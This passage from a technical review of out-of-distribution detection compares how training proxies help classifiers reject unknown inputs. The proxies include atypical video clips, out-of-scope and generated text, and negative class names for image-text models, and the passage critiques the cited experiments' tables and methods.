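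They used the synthetic people and the theatre clips for testing, which left 6,115 clips of four types as proxies. The other two test sets show more ordinary material. HMDB51 covers actions such as laughing and pouring, and the test classes from Moments in Time include flooding, giggling and peeling.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues tried random noise, Diving48 (clips of competitive dives) and Kinetics-400 (a broad collection of human actions). The table gives AUROC.

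| Proxies | HMDB51 | Moments in Time | Synthetic people | Theatre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.85 | 64.94 | 75.50 | 61.80 | 66.52 |
| Noise | 63.36 | 65.14 | 73.32 | 63.95 | 66.44 |
| Diving48 | 64.84 | 65.46 | 69.13 | 60.05 | 64.87 |
| Kinetics-400 | 66.84 | 72.53 | 79.78 | 71.29 | 72.61 |
| Atypical, four types | 69.43 | 74.01 | 82.03 | 74.62 | 75.02 |

The gains over the baseline from Kinetics and the atypical clips seem to come from the proxies themselves rather than from the extra training in fine-tuning. The network fine-tuned with noise got the same extra training and didn't improve on average. Scores were lower with a second network, the transformer TimeSformer, but the proxies ranked in much the same order. The published TimeSformer results for atypical clips are identical on HMDB51 and Moments in Time in all three metrics, so one set is probably a copying error.

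The atypical clips' lead over Kinetics is less certain. Sun and colleagues list the Kinetics classes they removed for overlapping with UCF101 or HMDB51, but the list leaves out playing the cello, pole vaulting and surfing, which are classes in both Kinetics and UCF101. If the list is accurate, the network learned to recognise surfing in UCF101 clips and to give uniform outputs for surfing in Kinetics clips. Removing the remaining overlap might have narrowed the 2.4-point gap.

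With every set of proxies, the network remained poor at detecting ordinary unseen actions. On HMDB51, the atypical clips lowered FPR95 only from 77.1% to 73.1%. Some of these errors may come from overlap between the datasets rather than from the network, because HMDB51 has classes for diving and fencing, which are also known actions in UCF101, and neither is on the list of removed classes.

### How a narrow set of real clips can do harm

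Diving videos lowered AUROC by 6.4 points on synthetic people and by 1.7 on average. Noise did less damage, probably because a network can recognise noise without changing much about how it processes real video.

Real clips share features with the known classes. To lower its confidence on a diving clip, the network may have to give less weight to water or a somersaulting body, and UCF101 has swimming and gymnastics classes that depend on these features. Confidence on those known clips then falls, while confidence on an unknown clip of a synthetic person, with no pool in the scene, stays the same. AUROC compares confidence on known and unknown clips, so it drops even if confidence doesn't rise on any unknown clip.

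Some of the harm may come from a labelling problem, since diving and cliff diving are also UCF101 classes. But they are only two of the 93 classes left after the removals, so even if every known dive scored as less familiar than every unknown video, AUROC would fall by little more than two points.

A classifier trained on a narrow set can also learn too simple a rule. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, showed this with coloured digits, where the normal class was all red digits and the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained with coloured letters as outliers reached an AUROC of 98%, while one trained only with blue anomalies reached 75% on anomalies of all colours. They then used a generator to change each anomaly into an image that the classifier should accept as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator correctly turned anomalies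 red or into a one. For the other classifier, the changes made some sense for a blue digit but not for a cyan or yellow one, which suggests that it had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

### From one type to four

Sun and colleagues trained a network with every combination of the four atypical types, keeping the total number of proxies constant. The table gives the average AUROC over the four test sets.

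| Types | Combinations | Worst combination | Mean | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60.82 | 68.59 | 73.35 |
| 2 | 6 | 65.96 | 71.34 | 74.92 |
| 3 | 4 | 70.45 | 72.83 | 75.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 75.02 | 75.02 | 75.02 |

They conclude that even one type improves on training without proxies and that each further type helps. The means support this, but eight of the 16 pairings of a single type with a test set are below the baseline.

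The best single type is within two points of all four together, while the worst is 14 points behind. Variety therefore helps mainly by protecting against a bad choice, since a user can't test the choice on unknowns that haven't appeared yet. Mixing also has some benefit of its own, because every pair did better than the average of its two members, but only two of the six pairs beat their better member.

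The number of different clips may have varied. UCF101's standard training set has about 9,500 clips, but there are only 1,058 animation clips, so matching the known samples with animation alone would have meant repeating clips many times. Going from one type to four would then also have added new clips. This can't be the whole explanation, because accident clips did worse on average than animation clips even though there are far more of them.

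Sun and colleagues did not vary the share of proxies, so their results don't show whether a smaller share of varied clips would do as well. They also report no repeated runs, so the difference between 75.22 and 75.02 is too small to interpret, but the much larger differences between types are still meaningful.

### What transfers to what

The results for single types and selected combinations show how specific the transfer is:

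| Proxies | HMDB51 | Moments in Time | Synthetic people | Theatre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.85 | 64.94 | 75.50 | 61.80 | 66.52 |
| Abnormal events | 60.81 | 61.98 | 66.78 | 53.71 | 60.82 |
| Science fiction | 68.14 | 62.85 | 66.41 | 78.73 | 69.03 |
| Accidents | 66.05 | 74.39 | 84.93 | 59.29 | 71.17 |
| Animation | 67.01 | 66.86 | 69.86 | 89.66 | 73.35 |
| Animation and science fiction | 66.03 | 65.35 | 65.95 | 91.18 | 72.13 |
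| Abnormal events and accidents | 65.77 | 73.46 | 83.28 | 56.26 | 69.69 |
| Animation and accidents | 68.09 | 75.30 | 82.94 | 73.34 | 74.92 |

Animation and science fiction together raise AUROC on theatre from 61.80% to 91.18% but lower it on synthetic people by almost ten points. Abnormal events and accidents together improve detection of synthetic people but reduce AUROC on theatre to 56.26%. Whether each pair seems to help therefore depends on which of the two test sets a researcher uses.

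Some of these links make sense. Theatre shares costumes, stage-like lighting and exaggerated movement with many animated and science-fiction films, and the Moments in Time classes include breaking, flooding and leaking, which are close to accidents. Other results are surprising. Animation made computer-rendered people harder to detect rather than easier. Abnormal events helped with nothing, perhaps because two of their three sources each show a single walkway from a fixed camera.

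Animation and accidents work well together because each helps where the other is weak. The pair keeps most of the accidents' benefit on synthetic people and about 40% of animation's benefit on theatre. But when the number of proxies is fixed, adding a type leaves fewer proxies of the others. Someone who expects theatre clips would do much better with animation alone (89.66%) than with all four types (74.62%).

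Both of these test sets come from the same collection as the proxies. According to july98's *Atypical Dataset* page, the team resized and re-encoded all the clips to a common format, so a network might recognise the processing rather than the content. If that were the main cue, every type would help on both test sets, but abnormal events made results worse on both. The link between animation and theatre is more doubtful, because the team collected both from YouTube and cut them into similarly short clips. The results on HMDB51 and Moments in Time avoid this problem, and the four types together improved them by 5.6 and 9.1 points.

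Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found the same kind of harm with a single normal class. They compared detectors trained on normal data plus one class of anomalies with detectors trained on normal data alone, using the same target false-alarm rate. In clothing images with tops as the normal class, training with shirts, which look like tops, made pullovers easier to detect, but detection of dissimilar items such as boots stayed the same or got much worse. In radio signals, training on one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a closely related kind from almost zero to over 93%, but detection of two other kinds fell by more than 50%.

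Anomalies unlike the normal class did little harm. With sneakers as the training anomalies, detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to at least 80%, and detection of other classes hardly changed. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data cause larger changes in how the detector scores everything else. Mixing shirts with sneakers improved detection of most classes but made trousers harder to detect at all three mixing ratios.

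The videos don't follow this pattern closely. Animation looks very different from UCF101, yet it lowered AUROC on synthetic people by 5.6 points. Such side effects may be harder to predict when there are several known classes. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure how close each type is to the known clips.

Even a varied set of proxies can fail to prepare a classifier for an unusual kind of unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure with 597 ImageNet classes helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most test sets but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from natural photographs.

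### The same question with photographs

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, separated the effect of variety from that of number more cleanly. They used CIFAR-100 as the known classes and small versions of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's standard thousand classes as proxies. First they reduced the number of images to 10% but kept all thousand classes, which hardly affected detection. When they then reduced the classes to 100 and held the number of images at 10%, detection became significantly worse with every method they tried.

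A hundred complete ImageNet classes contain about 128,000 images, a tenth of the pool, so this experiment didn't need to repeat images. But Yao and colleagues' six test sets contain only far unknowns, so the result may not hold for near ones.

They also prove that a more varied set of proxies can't raise their upper bound on detection error. Any detector that correctly rejects a large collection also rejects every smaller collection inside it. Adding classes therefore leaves fewer detectors that fit the training data perfectly, and the worst remaining detector can't do worse on real unknowns than the worst one did before. But this result covers only the worst case, and it assumes that new classes are added without replacing old ones. An actual detector can still get worse. The video classifier's average AUROC fell from 73.35% to 71.01% when abnormal events replaced some of the animation.

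When no new classes are available, mixing proxies can add some variety. Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends pairs of proxies and tends to give more weight to the one that the network still scores as more similar to the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a detector set to accept 95% of known samples also accepted 16.3% of unknowns without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary mixing and 8.5% with diverseMix. Closed-set accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 74.8%. With 200 ImageNet classes known, diverseMix had a higher AUROC than plain Outlier Exposure on far unknowns (91.35% against 90.51%) but a slightly lower AUROC on near unknowns (86.36% against 86.86%).

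### Accuracy on the known actions

Sun and colleagues report no closed-set accuracy for their detection experiments, so it isn't known whether the atypical clips made the classifier worse at naming actions. They could have, because the accident videos probably include people falling off skateboards and surfboards, and skateboarding and surfing are both known classes. The classifier is trained to give a uniform output on such clips, even though it should recognise the action.

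Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the damage, since their clips resemble the training clips. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested CIFAR-10 networks on images of the known classes under changed conditions, and the network trained with Outlier Exposure did worse than the one trained without it. The equivalent test for the action classifier would use known actions in an unfamiliar style, such as a fencing match in a science-fiction film.

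## Proxies made of words: out-of-scope requests, generated text and negative class names

Users of a voice assistant rarely know exactly what it can do, so some of their requests fall outside its skills. If someone asks a banking assistant for a sports score, it should say that it can't help instead of reading out an account balance. Researchers call the assistant's skills intents. These are its known classes, and out-of-scope requests are the unknowns.

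### More out-of-scope requests in training

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CLINC150 dataset for this problem. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests for 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them. Out-of-scope requests are expensive to collect because someone who knows all 150 intents has to check each one. Only about 69% of the requests workers wrote for out-of-scope prompts were really out of scope.

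In the standard version, a classifier trains on 100 requests per intent, plus a reject class of 100 out-of-scope requests. The test uses 1,000 other out-of-scope requests, written for different prompts, so their topics are mostly new but their style matches the training data. One variant halves the in-scope training requests, and another raises the out-of-scope training requests to 250. The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language network, and the average for all seven classifiers tested. Recall is the percentage of out-of-scope requests that the classifier rejects.

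| In-scope requests | Out-of-scope requests | Share ρ | BERT: in-scope accuracy | BERT: recall | Average: in-scope accuracy | Average: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 96.9 | 40.3 | 92.1 | 27.2 |
| 7,500 | 100 | 1.3% | 96.4 | 40.9 | 89.9 | 32.3 |
| 15,000 | 250 | 1.6% | 96.7 | 59.2 | 92.0 | 43.4 |

Adding 150 out-of-scope requests raised average recall by 16 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Larson and colleagues attribute such gains to the larger share of out-of-scope requests, but the middle row suggests that the share matters less than the number of different examples. Under the ideal solution for a reject class, doubling the ratio of proxies to known samples adds 0.69 to the log-odds of rejection, and multiplying it by 2.5 adds 0.92. If only this shift mattered, halving the in-scope data should have produced about three quarters of the gain, but it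 produced about a third on average and almost nothing for BERT. The comparison isn't perfect, because halving the in-scope data also weakens the classifier.

With only 100 out-of-scope requests to train on, BERT did better without a reject class. A threshold on its class probabilities caught 52.3% of out-of-scope requests, and in-scope accuracy was 96.2%. The threshold still required out-of-scope examples, because Larson and colleagues chose it on validation data that included them.

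They also tried easy-to-collect proxies, adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 real out-of-scope requests. A first classifier decided whether a request was in scope, and a second named the intent. Although proxies made up half of the first classifier's data, BERT's recall was only 40.4%. The same two-stage design reached 46.5% when trained on the 250 real requests and just 1,000 in-scope ones. Three simpler classifiers did better with the Wikipedia sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues had used Wikipedia sentences successfully, but their unknowns were other kinds of text. An out-of-scope request looks much like an in-scope one, and a strong classifier can recognise an encyclopedia sentence by its style while learning little about requests.

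### Mixed requests and borrowed sentences

In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) train a reject class on two kinds of proxies, without collecting any out-of-scope requests. The first are mixtures of BERT's features for two requests with different intents, made as in PROSER but with every mixing proportion equally likely. The second are sentences borrowed from about half a million questions, film reviews and business reviews. A batch has roughly 100 known requests, 100 borrowed sentences and 400 mixtures, so ρ is about 83%.

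They treat a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known and use the rest only for testing, so this tests transfer. The table gives accuracy on CLINC150, with all unknown requests counted as one extra class. The first column of results is for a classifier trained without proxies and combined with a separate outlier detector.

| Intents known | No proxies, outlier detector | Borrowed only | Mixtures only | Both |
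|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.5 | 37.6 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| 75% | 86.3 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 88.1 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that mixtures matter much more than borrowed sentences. Borrowed sentences alone did far worse than the outlier detector, probably because a film review looks nothing like a request. But adding them to the mixtures, which can't represent anything far from the known intents, raised the score by four to six points. The benefit of using both shrinks as more intents become known. When 75% are known, it is under two points, and the F1 score on known intents is almost the same as the outlier detector's (89.5% against 89.6%).

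They also varied the number of each kind separately. With mixtures alone, performance rose quickly at first, then slowly as more were added. Even a few dozen borrowed sentences helped when used without mixtures, though much less.

In a third test, on requests to a bank, Zhan and colleagues kept 100 known requests and 100 borrowed sentences in each batch and raised the number of mixtures from 0 to 5,000. Accuracy was similar over a wide range but dropped significantly at 5,000. They suspect that some mixtures landed inside known classes, the occupation problem that Koch and colleagues describe. The larger share of proxies could also explain the drop by itself. At 400 mixtures, there are five proxies for every known request, so an ideal classifier accepts a request only where the density of known requests is at least five times that of proxies. At 5,000, the density must be at least 51 times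 that of proxies. The classifier would then reject many valid requests even if every mixture were a perfect proxy, and a threshold chosen afterwards could recover some of the loss. The method uses no threshold, which Zhan and colleagues consider an advantage, but this makes it sensitive to the share of proxies.

The source of the borrowed sentences made little difference. Replacing them with banking requests or programming questions changed accuracy by about one point at most. Banking requests were the best source when a quarter of the intents were known and the worst when three quarters were, possibly because CLINC150 includes banking intents. When more of those intents are known, more of the banking requests in the reject class actually belong to a known intent. This test always included the mixtures, so the source may still matter when borrowed sentences are the only proxies.

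*DROID* (2025) uses the same two kinds of proxies and tests 50 to 4,000 borrowed sentences and 50 to 16,000 mixtures. Results were most stable with about 500 of each per epoch, so adding more didn't keep helping as it did in AP-OOD.

### Proxies written by a language model

A language model can write proxies that are closer to the expected unknowns than borrowed sentences are. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, use Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in two ways:

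- For near unknowns, the prompt contains examples of the known text and asks for something related. For instance, it shows online comments and asks for film reviews with the same sentiment.
- For far unknowns, the known text would be a poor guide. The model first writes a few examples from a description alone, such as maths problems of varying difficulty. A second prompt includes these examples and asks for more.

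A filter then removes invalid, repetitive, very long and very short texts. The detector is a smaller language model, Llama 2, fine-tuned with three outputs, which for toxicity detection are toxic, non-toxic and a reject class. Each class has a similar number of samples, so proxies make up about a third of the data.

The table gives the percentage of unknown texts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. The known texts are online comments, labelled by toxicity, or conversations about non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, labelled by harmfulness. "Real outliers" means training on samples from the same dataset as the test unknowns.

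| Known texts | Unknown texts | No proxies, best of four scores | Generated proxies | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Programming problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
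| Unethical behaviour | Sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Generated proxies work as well as real outliers on far unknowns but less well on near ones. They still work much better than no proxies, even when a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, writes them. With that model's proxies, the detector accepted 13.6% of film reviews and 18.8% of statements about minorities.

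However, these eight tests provide little evidence about transfer, because each prompt describes the unknowns that the detector will be tested on. The maths prompt even specifies that the final answer should come after four hash signs, as in the test dataset, and the prompt for statements about minorities names the groups.

Abbas and colleagues ran one cleaner experiment. They trained a detector with generated maths problems and statements about minorities, but no code, and it accepted none of the real programming problems. This shows transfer to an unknown class, but one that is far from the known classes and resembles the maths proxies in form. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), an open-source tool for building text classifiers, uses a finer scale that would suit such tests, separating held-out intents from the same category, held-out intents from other categories, text from another dataset, and gibberish.

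Some of the "unknown" classes are also questionable. A moderator would want a toxicity classifier to flag a toxic statement about a minority, but this training puts it in the reject class. The detector failed to reject 145 such statements and gave 111 of them the correct toxicity label. Abbas and colleagues see this as a sign that the errors are reasonable, but it also suggests that these texts belong to the known classes.

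This overlap may explain the loss of accuracy in some tests. With sex, drugs and weapons as the unknown topics, accuracy on known texts fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Real outliers also lowered it, to 73.5%. A separate detector avoids the problem. When one copy of the network classified the texts and another rejected outliers, accuracy on comments stayed at 92.0%, and detection was about as good as with three outputs.

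Abbas and colleagues used a separate detector for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to give answers people prefer. Their reward model picks the preferred answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning ones. They left it unchanged and trained one additional layer to tell chat from reasoning, so that developers can ignore the scores on reasoning. The layer was right 94.8% of the time when trained with generated proxies and 95.2% when trained with real outliers.

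They also used the reject output to decide which inputs a classifier should skip. When the known texts were comments, this lowered the error rate more than confidence scores did. On the two harder topic pairs, MSP did slightly better even though it skipped fewer unknowns, because it also skipped known texts that the classifier was likely to get wrong. They didn't try multiplying the two, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' (1 − r)m, which might combine these advantages. They also didn't vary the number of generated texts, although they expect more texts to help.

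*Vision Also You Need* (2026) also found that near and far unknowns need different procedures when a language model that accepts images proposes the outliers. If the prompt includes images of known classes, the proposals stay close to those classes, which suits near unknowns but fails for far ones. For far unknowns, the method starts from text alone, generates pictures of the first proposals and shows them to the model to refine the list.

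### Adding words to the list of class names

Existing requests can serve as negative examples. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose from a short list of intents or answer "out of scope". It also trains the model on a copy of each request, with the right intent removed from the list and "out of scope" as the correct answer. Half of the examples are therefore negative, and the model can't recognise them by their style because the same requests appear in both halves.

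Image-text models such as CLIP also choose from a list of class names. They turn a photograph and each name into vectors and pick the name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. They can reject an image only if the list also contains other names. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and treated an image as unknown if one of these strings was the best match.

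The model classified each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, first with all thousand class names as options and then with the correct one removed. In the second test, any class name it picks is wrong, so without negative words it makes 50,000 errors.

| Model | Accuracy, no words | Accuracy, 500 words | Accuracy, 2,500 words | Errors, 500 words | Errors, 2,500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
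| CLIP | 62.1 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 41,428 | 35,092 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 60.6 | 58.2 | 39,528 | 34,360 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 33,287 | 26,110 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 29,172 | 22,872 |

For ImageBind, 2,500 words cut the errors by slightly more than half but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The first 500 words removed about eight errors for every correct answer lost, and the next 2,000 removed fewer than four.

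A calculation shows why the exchange gets worse. Let u be the chance that a random string matches a photograph better than every class name in the list. The chance that at least one of M strings does so is 1 − (1 − u)^M. Suppose u is 0.0001 for a photograph of a husky while "husky" is in the list, and 0.001 once it has been removed and "malamute" is the best remaining name. Then 500 strings reject 5% of such photographs when "husky" is in the list and 39% when it is not. With 2,500 strings, the figures are 22% and 92%. Once most of the easy unknowns have been rejected, known images make up a larger share of the additional rejections.

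Real photographs differ widely in u. With ImageBind, the first 500 words removed 42% of the errors and all 2,500 removed 54%. If every photograph had the same u, the first 500 would have removed only about 14%, so many errors must be very easy to catch. With CLIP, most of the errors that 500 random words removed already had low confidence, so a confidence threshold could have caught them. With ImageBind, the words also removed confident errors, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 79.1% to 84.6% with 2,500 words.

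This trade-off differs from that of adding proxies in training because the model doesn't change. A trained network can adjust its features to separate foxes from huskies, so its accuracy may stay the same or even rise. An added word only competes with the existing names, so it can displace a correct answer but can't fix a wrong one, and accuracy can't rise as the list grows. The share of proxies and the loss weight have no equivalent here. Listing the same word twice changes nothing when the model picks the best match, so only different words count. The user can undo the effect by deleting the words.

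The position of the negatives matters as well as their number. Miller and colleagues also tried random vectors instead of words. With 2,500 of them, SigLIP's accuracy fell to 21.1%, while LanguageBind, another image-text model, rejected almost nothing. Results also varied between object detectors. With 100 random words, one detector made 84% fewer errors on unknown objects and its mAP fell only from 43.0% to 40.1%, but another became worse at separating unknown objects from known ones.

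Real class names didn't solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues added names loosely related to the ImageNet classes, but treated them as extra classes to predict rather than rejecting images that matched them. As the list of names grew, both accuracy and the handling of unknowns got worse.

### Choosing negative names

NegLabel, the method that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced, chooses its negatives deliberately. It compares tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet with the known class names and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar to them. It then calculates

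S = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the known names and B the same sum over the negative ones. A low S marks an unknown.

With τ at 0.01, small differences in similarity change S a lot. If the best known name has a similarity of 0.28 and the best negative 0.25, and the other names are negligible, S is 0.95. If the best negative has a similarity of 0.30 instead, S is 0.12. The negative names affect only S, so they don't change which known class the model picks for an image it accepts. With CLIP on a standard ImageNet benchmark, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of unknowns at the threshold where it accepted 95% of known images.

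Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why NegLabel uses so many negative words. Suppose each word matches a known image with probability 1% and an unknown one with probability 2%, independently of the other words. With 100 words, known images average 1 match and unknown ones 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations about 10 and 14, so the groups barely overlap. But because NegLabel takes the most distant words first, each added word is closer to the known classes and more likely to match a known image.

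To limit the effect of such false matches, NegLabel splits the words into groups and averages S over them. If one false match lowers S to 0.12 in one of 100 groups and the other groups score close to 1, the average is still about 0.99. The drawback is that a wolf photograph matched only by the word "wolf" would get the same average.

Words far from every known class are also unlikely to name a near unknown. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators labelled an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the class in their original label. As in Palechor and colleagues' tests, the known and unknown images come from the same collection.

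Rozumnyi and colleagues used NegLabel's score with several vocabularies, including 5,000 distant WordNet words and about 19,600 names from GPT-5.4, which listed 20 close relatives of each known class. The table gives the percentage of unknowns accepted at the 95% threshold, averaged over eight models.

| Unknowns | Distant words | Close relatives | Both | True names of the unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
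| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| Places | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Plants | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |

Closely related words helped most on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and distant words did best on scenes and plants. Using both narrowly gave the best average over the 13 other test sets (46.8%, against 47.2% for distant words alone; lower is better).

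The effect of adding names also depended on the set of unknowns. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten lists from GPT-5.4 and varied how many relatives of each class they kept. On NINCO, going from 5 to 60 per class lowered the acceptance rate from 49.9% to 40.6%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the rate levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 per class and rose to 60.9% with the full pool of about 74. Adding 20,000 distant words to the 20 relatives per class raised the rate to 62.8%. The distant words rarely describe the unknown fish or tool in the photograph but can match a known image by chance.

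The prompt has a similar effect. EOE, an earlier method, has three prompts for generating likely outlier categories with a language model. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the prompt for fine-grained categories had the lowest acceptance rate, 70.2%, compared with 78.4% and 83.4% for the others. On Places, the same prompt was the worst of the three by about 12 points. Even when the prompt stayed the same, results on Fi-ImageNet-1k had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across lists of categories.

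*NegAS* (2026), which uses negative names for object detection, also attributes differences between test sets to how well the names cover the unknown objects. Adding random noise to the name vectors, so that each covers a slightly wider area, helped on OpenImages but did little on COCO, where coverage was already sufficient. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) notes that NegLabel selects names by the distance between texts, although detection compares texts with images. Jiang and colleagues had considered choosing words far from the known images instead, but their method assumes that no such images are available.

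The last column of the table uses the unknowns' true names as the vocabulary, which isn't possible in practice because nobody has that list in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from it that the models already represent images well enough and that the choice of words is what limits detection. The gap between 58.6% and 13.8% may slightly overstate the effect of word choice, because the true list has only 522 names and gives known images far fewer chances of a false match than a list of 19,600.
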